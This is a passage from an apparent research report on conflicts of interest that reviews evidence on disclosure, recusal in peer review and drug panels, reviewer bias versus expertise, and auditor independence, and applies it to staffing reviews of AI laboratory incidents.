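This is discounting by label, where a reader takes off about the same amount for the funder's name however good the trial is. A reader who discounts by quality instead looks for weaknesses that a conflict might have produced, such as a short follow-up or a missing control group, and trusts the trial less for each one. The researchers were troubled by discounting by label, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that rigour "should be a primary determinant" of a trial's credibility. A rigorous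 trial leaves its sponsor fewer ways to tilt the result, so a fixed discount is probably too harsh on the best company-funded trials and too lenient on the worst.

However, the doctors' distrust may be reasonable. The Incidental Economist points out that a reader cannot see whether a company withheld data, left an unfavourable trial unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these things happen more often in company research, it is rational to trust that research less than other research of the same visible quality. But the examples of misconduct do not show how much more often these things happen, so nobody can say how large the discount should be.

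Readers of an incident report cannot tell which logs a reviewer chose not to open, so it is reasonable for them to trust the report somewhat less if the reviewer has ties to the lab, even if it looks thorough. Those ties are less reason to doubt the timeline than to doubt the reviewer's opinions of the managers.

It is also doubtful whether doctors discount this way in ordinary reading. Kesselheim's participants knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post that defends their scepticism. Anyone who knows that will look at the funding line, and most doctors know they are supposed to distrust company money.

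Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, avoided this problem. They told Dutch psychiatrists only that they wanted to learn how psychiatrists evaluate research, and showed each of them one summary of an invented antipsychotic trial. The 395 who completed the survey rated its credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 when the summary said a drug company had funded the trial and 4.76 when it mentioned no such funding. The difference of 0.12 was well within the margin of error (−0.28 to 0.47). The psychiatrists could be sceptical, since they rated the trial 0.81 points less credible when the new drug had done well. They also agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they did not apply that belief to the summary in front of them. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in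 abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, likewise found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

### Patients and their own doctors

The lottery experiments suggested that people feel less pressure to comply when a third party discloses the conflict. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, also found this pressure in a field experiment. A man on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut paid more than 250 passengers to complete a short survey. They could take $5 or enter a lottery that paid less on average. When the man recommended nothing, 8% chose the lottery, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. The passengers did not want to imply that he was biased or cost him his bonus.

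A hospital can avoid this by writing to patients before they see the doctor. Rose, Sah and colleagues tested this in 2015 and 2016 with 1,903 patients who had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year (*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, 2021). Some patients got an ordinary appointment reminder. Others got one that also disclosed the doctor's financial ties, either alone or with an explanation of their risks, their benefits, or both.

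Patients who received the disclosure were no more likely to miss or cancel their appointments. Of the 1,276 patients the researchers surveyed afterwards, 867 replied. Those who had received the disclosure knew more about their doctor's ties, but they trusted the doctor and the hospital as much as the other patients did. The explanations of risks and benefits made no detectable difference, but the trial might have missed a small effect of wording. *Physician Disclosures in the Real World of Conflicting Interests*, a ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry for the trial, describes a plan to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations between letters.

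*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that 57% of patients were aware of their doctor's conflict after the appointment, which is a lot for a single letter. But 66% said such disclosures did not influence their decisions about care, and only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. Sah suspects that patients were protecting their trust in someone they needed, since it is hard to look for another doctor while ill. Readers of an incident report have the same difficulty if there is only one report, because even if they distrust it, they have no other account to turn to.

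### Disclosure as a credential

A disclosure can also make the adviser seem more expert. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports one field study and five experiments on blogs. In several of the experiments, people aged 18 to 24 read a real blogger's post about making a small flat seem bigger, which praised an apartment-finding website. Some also saw a statement, in larger bold type, that the website had paid for the review. These readers trusted the blogger more than the others did, and were more inclined to follow the advice and visit the website, because they saw the blogger as more expert.

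Fewer than half of the readers who saw the disclosure could recall it, so most had probably taken it in without much thought. When the researchers asked people to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, the post became less persuasive. Even then, Sah reports, the post was often at least as persuasive as with no disclosure.

Sah describes a similar pattern among surgeons who told patients about their own bias towards surgery. In more than 250 recorded consultations with men who had early prostate cancer, 71% of patients chose surgery if the surgeon disclosed this bias, compared with 26% of the others. The two groups had not differed in how much they wanted surgery beforehand. But surgeons who mention their bias may also talk about the options differently, and a randomised experiment found a much smaller gap. About 450 men watched videos of an actor playing a surgeon, and 74% preferred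 surgery when the surgeon disclosed the bias, compared with 65% when he did not. The men who heard the disclosure had more faith in the surgeon's expertise, unsurprisingly, because the actor's lines included a reminder that he knew more about surgery than about radiation.

Many disclosures in AI incident reviews would have the same double meaning. A reviewer's three years on the laboratory's safety team are both a conflict of interest and a qualification, and a hurried reader may notice only the qualification. A disclosure about shares is less ambiguous, since owning shares does not make a reviewer more competent. To prompt readers to think about the conflict, the report's publisher could explain separately how the reviewer's past job might affect particular findings. This may not help much, since spelling out the risks in the hospital trial did not change patients' trust.

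### Public registers of payments

A public register can change the conduct of the people listed in it even if nobody looks them up. In June 2009, Massachusetts introduced a law requiring drug companies' payments to doctors to be made public. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used insurance claims to compare changes in doctors' prescribing there with changes in neighbouring states that had no such law. Prescriptions fell in all three drug classes studied (statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics), according to Medical Xpress (2020).

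Chao and Larkin (2023), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure and Social Image Incentives*, reached a similar result with four years of monthly data on 5,312 doctors and eight drug classes. After the law, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer marketed drugs than similar doctors in other states. The decline began before the state had released any data, so reactions to the figures from patients and hospital managers cannot have caused it. Some doctors apparently changed their habits because they did not want to look biased. Patients may have had little influence even after the release, since Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website listing such payments.

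These results fit the dots experiment, in which advisers gave up a conflict of interest when they knew they would have to disclose it. The doctors could likewise refuse a lunch or a speaking fee.

Doctors may also have overreacted. An early version of Guo and colleagues' study found that prescriptions fell most for brand-name drugs, as the law intended, but also fell for generics. Manchanda suggested in *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (Medical Xpress, 2017) that doctors who were monitoring themselves might be prescribing too little.

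Other doctors carried on much as before. Guo and colleagues found that the effect of disclosure varied widely between groups of doctors. Chao and Larkin called some doctors "immune to disclosure" and thought that outright bans might be necessary, according to UCLA Anderson Review. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) reports that drug companies still gave American doctors $3.6 billion in 2019, six years after disclosure became compulsory in all 50 states. An earlier version of that paper found that popular doctors and heavy prescribers, presumably the ones the companies most wanted to influence, kept receiving high consulting and speaking fees after disclosure.

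In *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, Huang, Li and Basu examined payments and prescribing from 2014 to 2019, when the national register was already running. They measured the altruism of 267 doctors by having them divide money between themselves and a stranger 25 times. Only 18% gave significantly more weight to the stranger's gain than to their own. The others received an average of $1,775 a year more from industry and, unlike the altruistic doctors, prescribed more of a drug after its maker had paid them. Because the register covered every doctor in the study, the study cannot show how much worse the less altruistic doctors would have been without it, but it does show that payments still had considerable influence despite public disclosure. Some of that influence may not be harmful, because doctors learn something useful from some meetings with drug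 companies. For heart drugs with few substitutes, prescribing rose after payments in both groups.

### Why readers did not react

Only the register studies measured what conflicted people did. The trials with reviewers, patients and readers of medical abstracts measured reactions to a disclosure, and could not establish whether the conflict had biased anything. The researchers in the coin-jar experiment knew what each jar was worth, but nobody knows what rating the 319 conflicted manuscripts deserved, and a reviewer who ignored a harmless government grant made no mistake. When a trial finds no reaction, readers may have ignored the disclosure, already assumed there was a conflict, or not known how to correct for it.

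Inattention probably explains why the Dutch psychiatrists rated the funded trial much like the other one, even though they believed that funding matters. It explains less of the results at the journal, where most reviewers remembered the disclosure, and at the hospital, where more than half of patients knew about their doctor's ties.

Readers who already assumed a conflict would learn nothing from having it confirmed, but hearing that there was none should reassure them. In the journal trial, reviewers who learned that the authors had no conflicts gave the same average rating, 2.62, as reviewers who had received no information. It is therefore unlikely that the journal's reviewers had been quietly discounting every paper. This can't be checked in the trial with patients, because all their doctors had large payments to disclose.

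For reviewers who did consider a conflict important, the most likely explanation seems to be that they had difficulty working out how to correct for it. They were fairly confident that they had known what to do with the information (3.93 out of 5), but less confident that the typical reviewer would (3.19). Journals could make that decision for them. John and colleagues suggest that editors routinely add a methodologist or an extra reviewer when a manuscript has serious conflicts, although they want such measures tested first, ideally in a randomised trial. The body that commissions an incident review could likewise decide in advance which ties require a back-check, so that readers would not have to work out for themselves how much to discount the findings.

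## Recusal in peer review and expert panels

Recusal keeps a conflicted person out of the judgment, so readers don't have to work out how much to discount that person's views. This is an advantage when even expert readers, such as the reviewers at the emergency medicine journal, hardly react to a disclosure. Grant agencies, journals and scientific conferences have long relied on recusal, often in specialised fields where the best judge of a piece of work is a friend, rival or former student of the person who did it. They therefore need rules on which ties are close enough to disqualify a reviewer, and for how long. Research on their panels suggests that recusal does not fully remove the influence of a tie, and that some ties make people better judges.

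### How close is too close

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends grant applications to committees of scientists called study sections. In guidance updated in November 2026, NIH distinguishes two degrees of recusal. People with an "out of the meeting" conflict, such as those who have a major role in an application or would gain directly from its funding, cannot serve on the committee. People with an "out of the room" conflict can serve, but they cannot read, discuss or score the application in question, and they leave while the others discuss it. Reviewers have this kind of conflict if, for example, they work at the applicant's institution, recently interviewed for a job there, provided a letter of support for the application, or have an indirect financial interest of more than $10,000.

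NIH reviewers have to declare their ties and those of close family members, but a scientific review officer decides what to do about them. Reviewers also certify their conflicts before and after the meeting. NIH generally does not count it as a conflict when a reviewer and an applicant work in the same scientific area, belong to the same research network, or appear on the same paper with a very long list of authors. Excluding reviewers for these ties would presumably leave too few.

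The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most other sciences, treats its panellists as special government employees, so federal criminal law covers their financial conflicts. Under the January 2026 version of NSF's conflict form, panellists who come across a listed person or institution must stop work immediately and contact the programme officer, who decides what happens next. Unlike Transformer's policy for its journalists, the form covers close friendships that would lead the panellist, or a reasonable person who knew about them, to question the panellist's impartiality.

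Medical journals leave more to the individual's judgment. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, sets no time limits or monetary thresholds for recusal. Under ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, reviewers must tell the editor about anything that could bias their opinion, and should withdraw "if the potential for bias exists". Editors with conflicts should also withdraw from decisions. If a reviewer declares a tie and reviews the paper anyway, ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* makes the editor responsible for interpreting the review in light of that tie. The main changes listed in The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026) cover matters such as the use of AI and access to trial data, but not recusal.

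The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, has automated much of its recusal process. Authors and reviewers list their employers, advisers and close relationships on the OpenReview website, which hides papers from reviewers who have declared the same institution as an author. NeurIPS (2026) counts every affiliation, including part-time consulting. Reviewers can also declare a conflict that only the programme chairs can see, which would suit an old quarrel or a private relationship. Chairs who doubt such a claim can ask an ethics committee to investigate, and authors who declare false conflicts to influence who reviews their work risk rejection without review. ICML (2026), the conflict policy of another large machine-learning conference, is nearly identical.

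| Tie | NIH grants | NSF | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employer | No period given | 12 months | 3 years |
| Co-author | 3 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| PhD adviser or student | 10 years | No limit | No limit given |
| Money | Over $10,000 in the last year | Any shares, or an honorarium in the last 12 months | Any consulting affiliation in the last 3 years |

These periods look like conventions, since there is no obvious reason why a former co-author should become impartial after three years at one agency and four at another. Their length still affects who can review. NSF's rule on past employers would let a researcher who left OpenAI 18 months ago judge a proposal from OpenAI, whereas NeurIPS would not let the same person see an OpenAI paper.

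The American agencies can also waive their rules. The federal regulation behind NIH's policy requires recusal even for an apparent conflict, but the NIH Director may grant a waiver if the review would otherwise be difficult or impractical and the reviewer's participation would not damage its integrity. NSF can waive most of its restrictions too. Because so few reviewers are qualified, almost every AI incident review could count as difficult or impractical without a waiver.

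Recusal from a single item suits a committee that handles dozens of applications, since a reviewer who misses one can still assess the rest. An incident review has only one case, so recusal from it means leaving the review. NIH's rules for contracts are a closer model. They are stricter and keep a reviewer with any conflict out of the whole meeting. An incident review could instead divide the work by task. A former employee might help interpret the logs, for example, but have no part in judging their former managers.

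### Applicants whose friends stood aside

In the 1990s, the Swedish Medical Research Council did not let reviewers score applicants with whom they had ties. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, found that this did not prevent favoritism. The council refused to release its scores, and the researchers obtained them only after an appeal court ruled that the scores were official documents.

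The scores covered 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships in 1995. A committee of five rated each applicant on scientific competence, from 0 to 4, and on other criteria. The council's records showed that about one in eight applicants was affiliated with a committee member. Wennerås and Wold used regression to compare applicants with similar publication records, controlling for sex, field, university, committee and other factors.

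Affiliated applicants scored 0.22 points higher for competence than unaffiliated applicants of the same sex and productivity. An unaffiliated applicant would have needed 67 more "impact points" (95% confidence interval 29 to 105) from publications to make up the difference. A paper earns as many points as its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal. The average applicant had 40 points in total. The study is famous for finding that men had an advantage over women, and the advantage of having a friend on the committee was about as large.

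The affiliated reviewers had not scored these applicants, so the extra points came from the other reviewers. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these supposedly neutral members had compensated by raising their scores. These reviewers may have wanted to please a colleague they would meet again at the next round, or assumed that anyone that colleague had trained must be good.

The affiliated applicants may also have been better in ways that publication counts miss. They had stronger publication records on average, and although the analysis adjusted for this, its best model explained less than half of the variation in competence scores. The estimate also depends on only about 14 affiliated applicants.

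But the pattern appeared again in later applications to the same funder. In *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008), Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten found that the bias against women had disappeared, with women scoring about 10% higher than comparable men. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%, even though that reviewer had again stood aside. According to Sandström (2011), both studies relied on conflicts that committee members had reported themselves. The comparison group may therefore have included applicants with undisclosed ties, which would make the true advantage of a tie larger than the studies suggest.

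Sandström adds that such studies are rare because data are lacking. NIH's review officers may not tell applicants whether a particular reviewer had a conflict, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat the Swedish analysis there. The regulation published on GovInfo addresses part of the problem. It presumes that members of a group that meets regularly have relationships with one another and may not be objective about each other's work, so NIH sends a member's application to a different study section.

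The Swedish results are a reason to extend that precaution to members' close associates. Suppose one of four people on an incident review once managed the engineer who configured the failed test. If the former manager sits out the discussion of the engineer's conduct, the other three must still work with the former manager the next day, and perhaps on the next review. It would be safer to have somebody outside the team assess the engineer's conduct.

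### What reviewers with ties know

Strict recusal makes a panel less informed if the people it excludes know more than their replacements. The economist Danielle Li adapted Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice to describe this trade-off between expertise and bias. In the model, a committee wants to fund an application if its expected quality is higher than U, the value of the best alternative use of the money. A reviewer from the applicant's own area can judge quality more precisely, but also gets a private benefit, B, if the application succeeds. This reviewer will recommend any application with an expected quality above U − B, including some that the committee would reject if it knew as much as the reviewer.

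The committee should still take the reviewer's advice as long as the recommended applications are worth more than U on average. As the bias B grows, the reviewer recommends weaker applications and the average falls. Once it falls below U, a recommendation no longer justifies funding an application, and the reviewer's expertise is wasted.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, estimated the two effects at NIH. A draft of the study, Li (2013), describes data on almost 100,000 applications. Researchers often apply with nearly finished work and publish it whether or not they get the grant, so Li could measure the quality of both rejected and funded projects by matching applications to the resulting papers and counting citations.

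Li treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so this measure also partly reflects an applicant's quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones, though their scientific qualifications are similar.

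Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as if the application's quality had improved by a quarter of a standard deviation. Reviewers were therefore biased towards their own area, but they were also better at identifying good research in it. On balance, treating these applicants as if they had no related reviewers would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%.

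That is a small margin, and the published paper says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The result also depends on citations, which may partly reflect tastes that the reviewers share with the rest of their field. Because NIH's recusal rules should already have removed recent collaborators, the study is about reviewers who know an applicant's work. It supports NIH's decision not to treat a shared research area as a conflict, but it does not show that NIH should readmit reviewers with close ties to an applicant.

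In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also worried that a field that looks like a club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions, a harm that citations would not capture. The same could happen in AI safety, where the main argument for using insiders is a shortage of qualified outsiders.

#### Committees drawn by lot

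The best evidence on closer ties comes from Spain. From 2002 to 2006, anyone who wanted to become a professor at a Spanish public university had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven. Officials chose the committee by lottery from all eligible evaluators, so among candidates whose former advisers were eligible, chance decided whose adviser served. Zinovyeva and Bagues used this lottery in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015) to measure how much such a tie helped a candidate.

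A draft, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), covers 967 exams and more than 31,000 applications, of which about 11% succeeded. It also compares the research records of the successful candidates over the following five years:

| Tie to a committee member | Increase in chance of promotion | Later research record, compared with others promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 78% | Weaker |
| Colleague from the same university | 35% | Weaker |
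| Weak tie, such as a shared thesis committee | 19% | Stronger |

Candidates promoted with the help of an adviser, co-author or colleague had also published less before the exam. These evaluators may have valued something that publications do not show, such as a willingness to help others, but Zinovyeva and Bagues doubted that this could explain such a large advantage. They concluded that when ties are close, bias outweighs any extra knowledge. Evaluators with weak ties seem to have used what they knew to pick better candidates, although this result was only marginally significant except in exams for associate professor, where it was much clearer.

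Spanish law required evaluators to step down if they were close friends or known enemies of a candidate. The lottery assigned 832 professors to judge their own doctoral students, and only 22 of them withdrew, about the same rate as evaluators in general. ICMJE's guidance has the same weakness, since it depends largely on reviewers to recognise and report their own conflicts. Choosing eminent evaluators in Spain would not have helped, because those with strong research records favoured their connections about as much as the others did.

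The problem was worse in small disciplines. Candidates there could expect an average of 0.14 advisers or co-authors on their committee, compared with 0.09 in larger disciplines, and about twice as many weak ties. Advisers and co-authors also had a larger effect on the result in these disciplines. Zinovyeva and Bagues recommended that, if necessary, the government should define disciplines broadly enough for conflict rules to work. For AI incidents, this would mean treating computer security or accident investigation as part of the field, and recruiting reviewers from those areas for questions that do not require experience training large models.

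#### Knowing the subject without knowing the people

Reviewers who know a subject well usually know the people in it too, so most studies cannot separate expertise from personal ties. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) separated them in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field of endocrine disease and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

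Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, a large effect given the scores' standard deviation of 1.7. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more faults. They also considered whether reviewers were protecting their own interests, for instance by marking down competitors, but the pattern of scores did not fit that explanation.

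Other studies found similar results. Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, describes research by Stephen Gallo and colleagues in which reviewers were harsher about work close to their own. *Potential bias in peer review of grant applications* reports that, at the Swiss National Science Foundation, reviewers at Swiss institutions gave lower scores than reviewers abroad, and that adjusting for other differences changed this gap little.

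This seems to contradict Li, who found that reviewers favoured their own area. One possible reason for the difference is that the NIH reviewers in Li's study knew whose work they were judging. If so, expertise makes reviewers harsher while knowing the person makes them kinder, and both effects apply to an insider. A former engineer at a laboratory might be quicker than a stranger to see that a test environment was badly isolated, but slower to blame the colleague who set it up. Replacing the engineer with a stranger would remove that reluctance, but the stranger might miss the fault.

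### Drug advisory committees

Grant reviewers have mostly academic ties, but many of the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have consulted for drug companies or hold their shares. The FDA asks panels of these experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, an advocacy group that has long criticised such financial ties, studied 221 panel meetings from 2001 to 2004. They reported in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006) that at least one voting participant had disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members had stood aside.

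Lurie and colleagues then recounted the votes on particular drugs without the conflicted members. In most cases the margin became less favourable to the drug, but the majority never changed sides. Recusal might still have changed the outcome, because conflicted members also speak at meetings. They may have persuaded colleagues who had no conflicts, as the Swedish reviewers may have done without even voting, and a recount leaves those colleagues' votes unchanged.

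Small biases are also hard to detect in a yes-or-no vote, because they change the result only when the panel is closely divided. An incident report, by contrast, contains dozens of judgments about causes, conduct and remedies, and a bias too small to reverse any of them could still make the whole report noticeably milder.

In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter used the votes of almost 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011 to examine which ties mattered. Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug had about one and a half times the odds of voting in its favour. The odds were about five times as high for members who sat on that company's advisory board and no other company's. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

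These are correlations, and a doctor may join a company's advisory board because they already believe in its drugs. But the pattern suggests that a rule based on the number of ties would exclude the wrong people. An evaluator who has worked with four AI laboratories has more ties to disclose than one who has worked only with the laboratory under review, but may well be less inclined to favour it. This reasoning holds for questions on which the laboratories are rivals, but it is weaker when they share an interest, such as whether an incident shows that the whole industry needs stricter rules.

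### Bias, noise and the size of the panel

Whether to prefer informed insiders or unbiased outsiders depends partly on how many reviewers there are, as a calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose that reviewers rate the severity of a laboratory's failure from one to ten, and that a correct rating exists. A reviewer's bias is how far their ratings would be off on average if they could judge many such incidents afresh. Noise is the scatter of their ratings around that average. A standard result in statistics combines the two:

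expected squared error = bias² + variance of the noise

A reviewer's expected squared error is the square of their bias plus the square of their standard deviation. For example, an insider who knows the systems well but tends to rate failures one point too mild, with a standard deviation of 1, has an expected squared error of 1² + 1² = 2. An outsider with no bias but a weaker grasp of the evidence, and therefore a standard deviation of 2, has an expected squared error of 0² + 2² = 4. If there can be only one reviewer, the biased insider is the better choice.

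With several reviewers whose ratings are averaged, independent errors partly cancel out, and the variance is divided by the number of reviewers, n. A bias that they all share does not cancel:

expected squared error of the panel = bias² + variance ÷ n

| Number of reviewers | All insiders | All outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
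| 10 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

Panels of insiders and panels of outsiders are equally accurate with three members, and outsiders do better with four or more. Adding insiders never brings their panel's error below 1, because averaging does not remove the bias they share. A larger panel of insiders may look more authoritative because its members agree, but their agreement partly reflects that bias.

A mixed panel does better than one made up only of insiders or only of outsiders. With two insiders and two outsiders, the average bias is half a point, which adds 0.25 to the expected squared error. Noise adds 0.625, for a total of 0.875. A panel of one insider and three outsiders has the same total.

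These results depend on the assumptions that a two-point error is four times as bad as a one-point error, that every reviewer has equal weight, and that all the insiders lean the same way. If two of the four insiders were a point too mild and the other two, perhaps former employees with a grievance, were a point too harsh, their biases would cancel and the error would fall to 0.25. Knowing the exact size of a shared bias would help just as much, because the panel could subtract it, but disclosure seldom reveals that size.

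The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers' errors are independent. Outsiders who all start from the laboratory's account of the incident will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors within each panel have a correlation of 0.2, the expected squared error rises to 1.6 for the four outsiders and 1.4 for the four insiders, so the insiders are again more accurate. Outsiders can also adopt the insiders' bias, as the Swedish committees seem to have done. If deference to colleagues in the field makes the outsiders' ratings half a point too mild, their expected squared error is 1.25 even with independent noise, and they lose their advantage. Reviewers should therefore record their ratings before they meet, and preferably before they read the laboratory's explanation.

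Averaging also poorly describes how a team establishes facts. If one reviewer in four finds the log entry that shows who approved a test, the others can check it, and then the whole team knows. A well-informed insider can be as useful as several outsiders in that kind of search, and the insider's bias does less harm as long as someone else has access to the same logs and looks for what the insider left out.

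## How auditors are kept independent, and whether it works

A company pays its auditor, whereas an applicant for a research grant does not pay the panel that scores the application. The company can also hire a different auditor if the current one is too strict. An AI laboratory that commissions an investigation of its own accident has the same power over its reviewer.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, explains in *Amendments to Rule 2-01, Qualifications of Accountants* that investors trust a company's accounts less if they doubt the auditor's independence. Telling investors about an auditor's conflict of interest may not help. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016), in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, found that disclosure made experienced valuers more biased towards their current client when the conflict already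 favoured that client. Regulators have therefore mostly tried to remove auditors' ties to the companies they audit or to check auditors' work.

### The rules in America and Europe

The main American rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Arthur Andersen had audited both. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk.

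The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling their audit clients nine kinds of non-audit services, including bookkeeping, valuation and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. An older SEC rule bars people working on an audit, and their immediate families, from owning any shares in the client. Under the Act's cooling-off period, a firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year.

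Sarbanes-Oxley also took the choice of auditor away from the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. A committee of outside directors, who may take no other fees from the company, must now appoint the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. This is partial payer separation, since the company still pays the auditor and the directors answer to its shareholders.

The largest change was outside inspection. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that sets standards for auditors, inspects samples of their work and punishes misconduct. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms cannot cut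 its funding. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified accountants, and an accountant can chair it only after at least five years out of practice. The quota guarantees the board some expertise without giving accountants a majority, and a panel reviewing an AI incident could use a similar quota for former laboratory staff.

Three former SEC chairmen testified to Congress in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, but the Act did not include it, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the United States, only the partners in charge have to rotate. Since 2016, the European Union has required its listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years and wait four years before rehiring the old one. Member states can extend the ten-year limit to 20 years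 if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner on an audit | 5 years, then 5 away | 7 years, then 3 away |
| Audit firm | No limit | 10 years, extendable to 20 or 24 |
| Cooling-off before a senior job at the client | 1 year | 2 years for the main audit partners |
| Other services for the client | Nine banned kinds | Longer banned list, and a cap on fees for the rest |

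### American oversight in 2026

Outside inspection depends on the inspector's budget and leadership, and the SEC controls both at the PCAOB. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the head of the PCAOB in July 2025, according to *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026). In January 2026 the SEC replaced her with Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the firms that the PCAOB inspects. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026, as Atkins announced in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

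Enforcement has also slowed. The board completed 37 cases in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. In August 2026, the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

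In September 2026 the PCAOB also voted unanimously to drop a safeguard that resembles some proposals for AI laboratories. Its 2024 standard would have required audit firms with more than 100 public clients to have at least one outsider who could "exercise independent judgment" oversee their quality controls, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (Ho) describes complaints about the standard's cost and workability. The PCAOB (2026) said the changes would cut costs without compromising its duty to protect investors.

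Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients, which could let them inspect more audits. The firms probably know where their weakest audits are, but an inspector who relies on a firm to point out problems is less likely to find the ones it has overlooked or would rather hide. An incident reviewer who lets the laboratory select the relevant logs takes the same risk.

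Not all the changes weaken the board. In November 2026 it created five specialised enforcement units, and it warned 97 firms that they were about to lose their registration, according to the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026). The SEC is also reviewing its auditor independence rules, partly because private equity investors are buying into accounting firms. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denies that it plans to weaken the rules, Ho reports in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*. The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* reports that no proposal will come before 2027. The SEC has also proposed exempting many more companies from having an auditor vouch for their internal financial controls, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

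Inspection results improved over the same period. Inspectors count an audit as deficient if the auditor didn't have enough evidence to support its opinion. Among the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), the share of inspected audits that were deficient fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

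*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questioned the fall in deficiency rates. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the PCAOB had not explained the faster fall, although it had published a staff study of the previous year's smaller one. The PCAOB published a staff update on the 2025 inspections in October, after the article appeared. The new chairman cannot be responsible for the whole improvement, because his predecessor, George Botic, told Thomson Reuters in 2025 that the rates were coming down again. But a deficiency rate depends on the inspectors' strictness as well as on the auditors' work, and outsiders cannot separate the two unless someone re-inspects a sample of the inspections.

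### Experiments on taking a side

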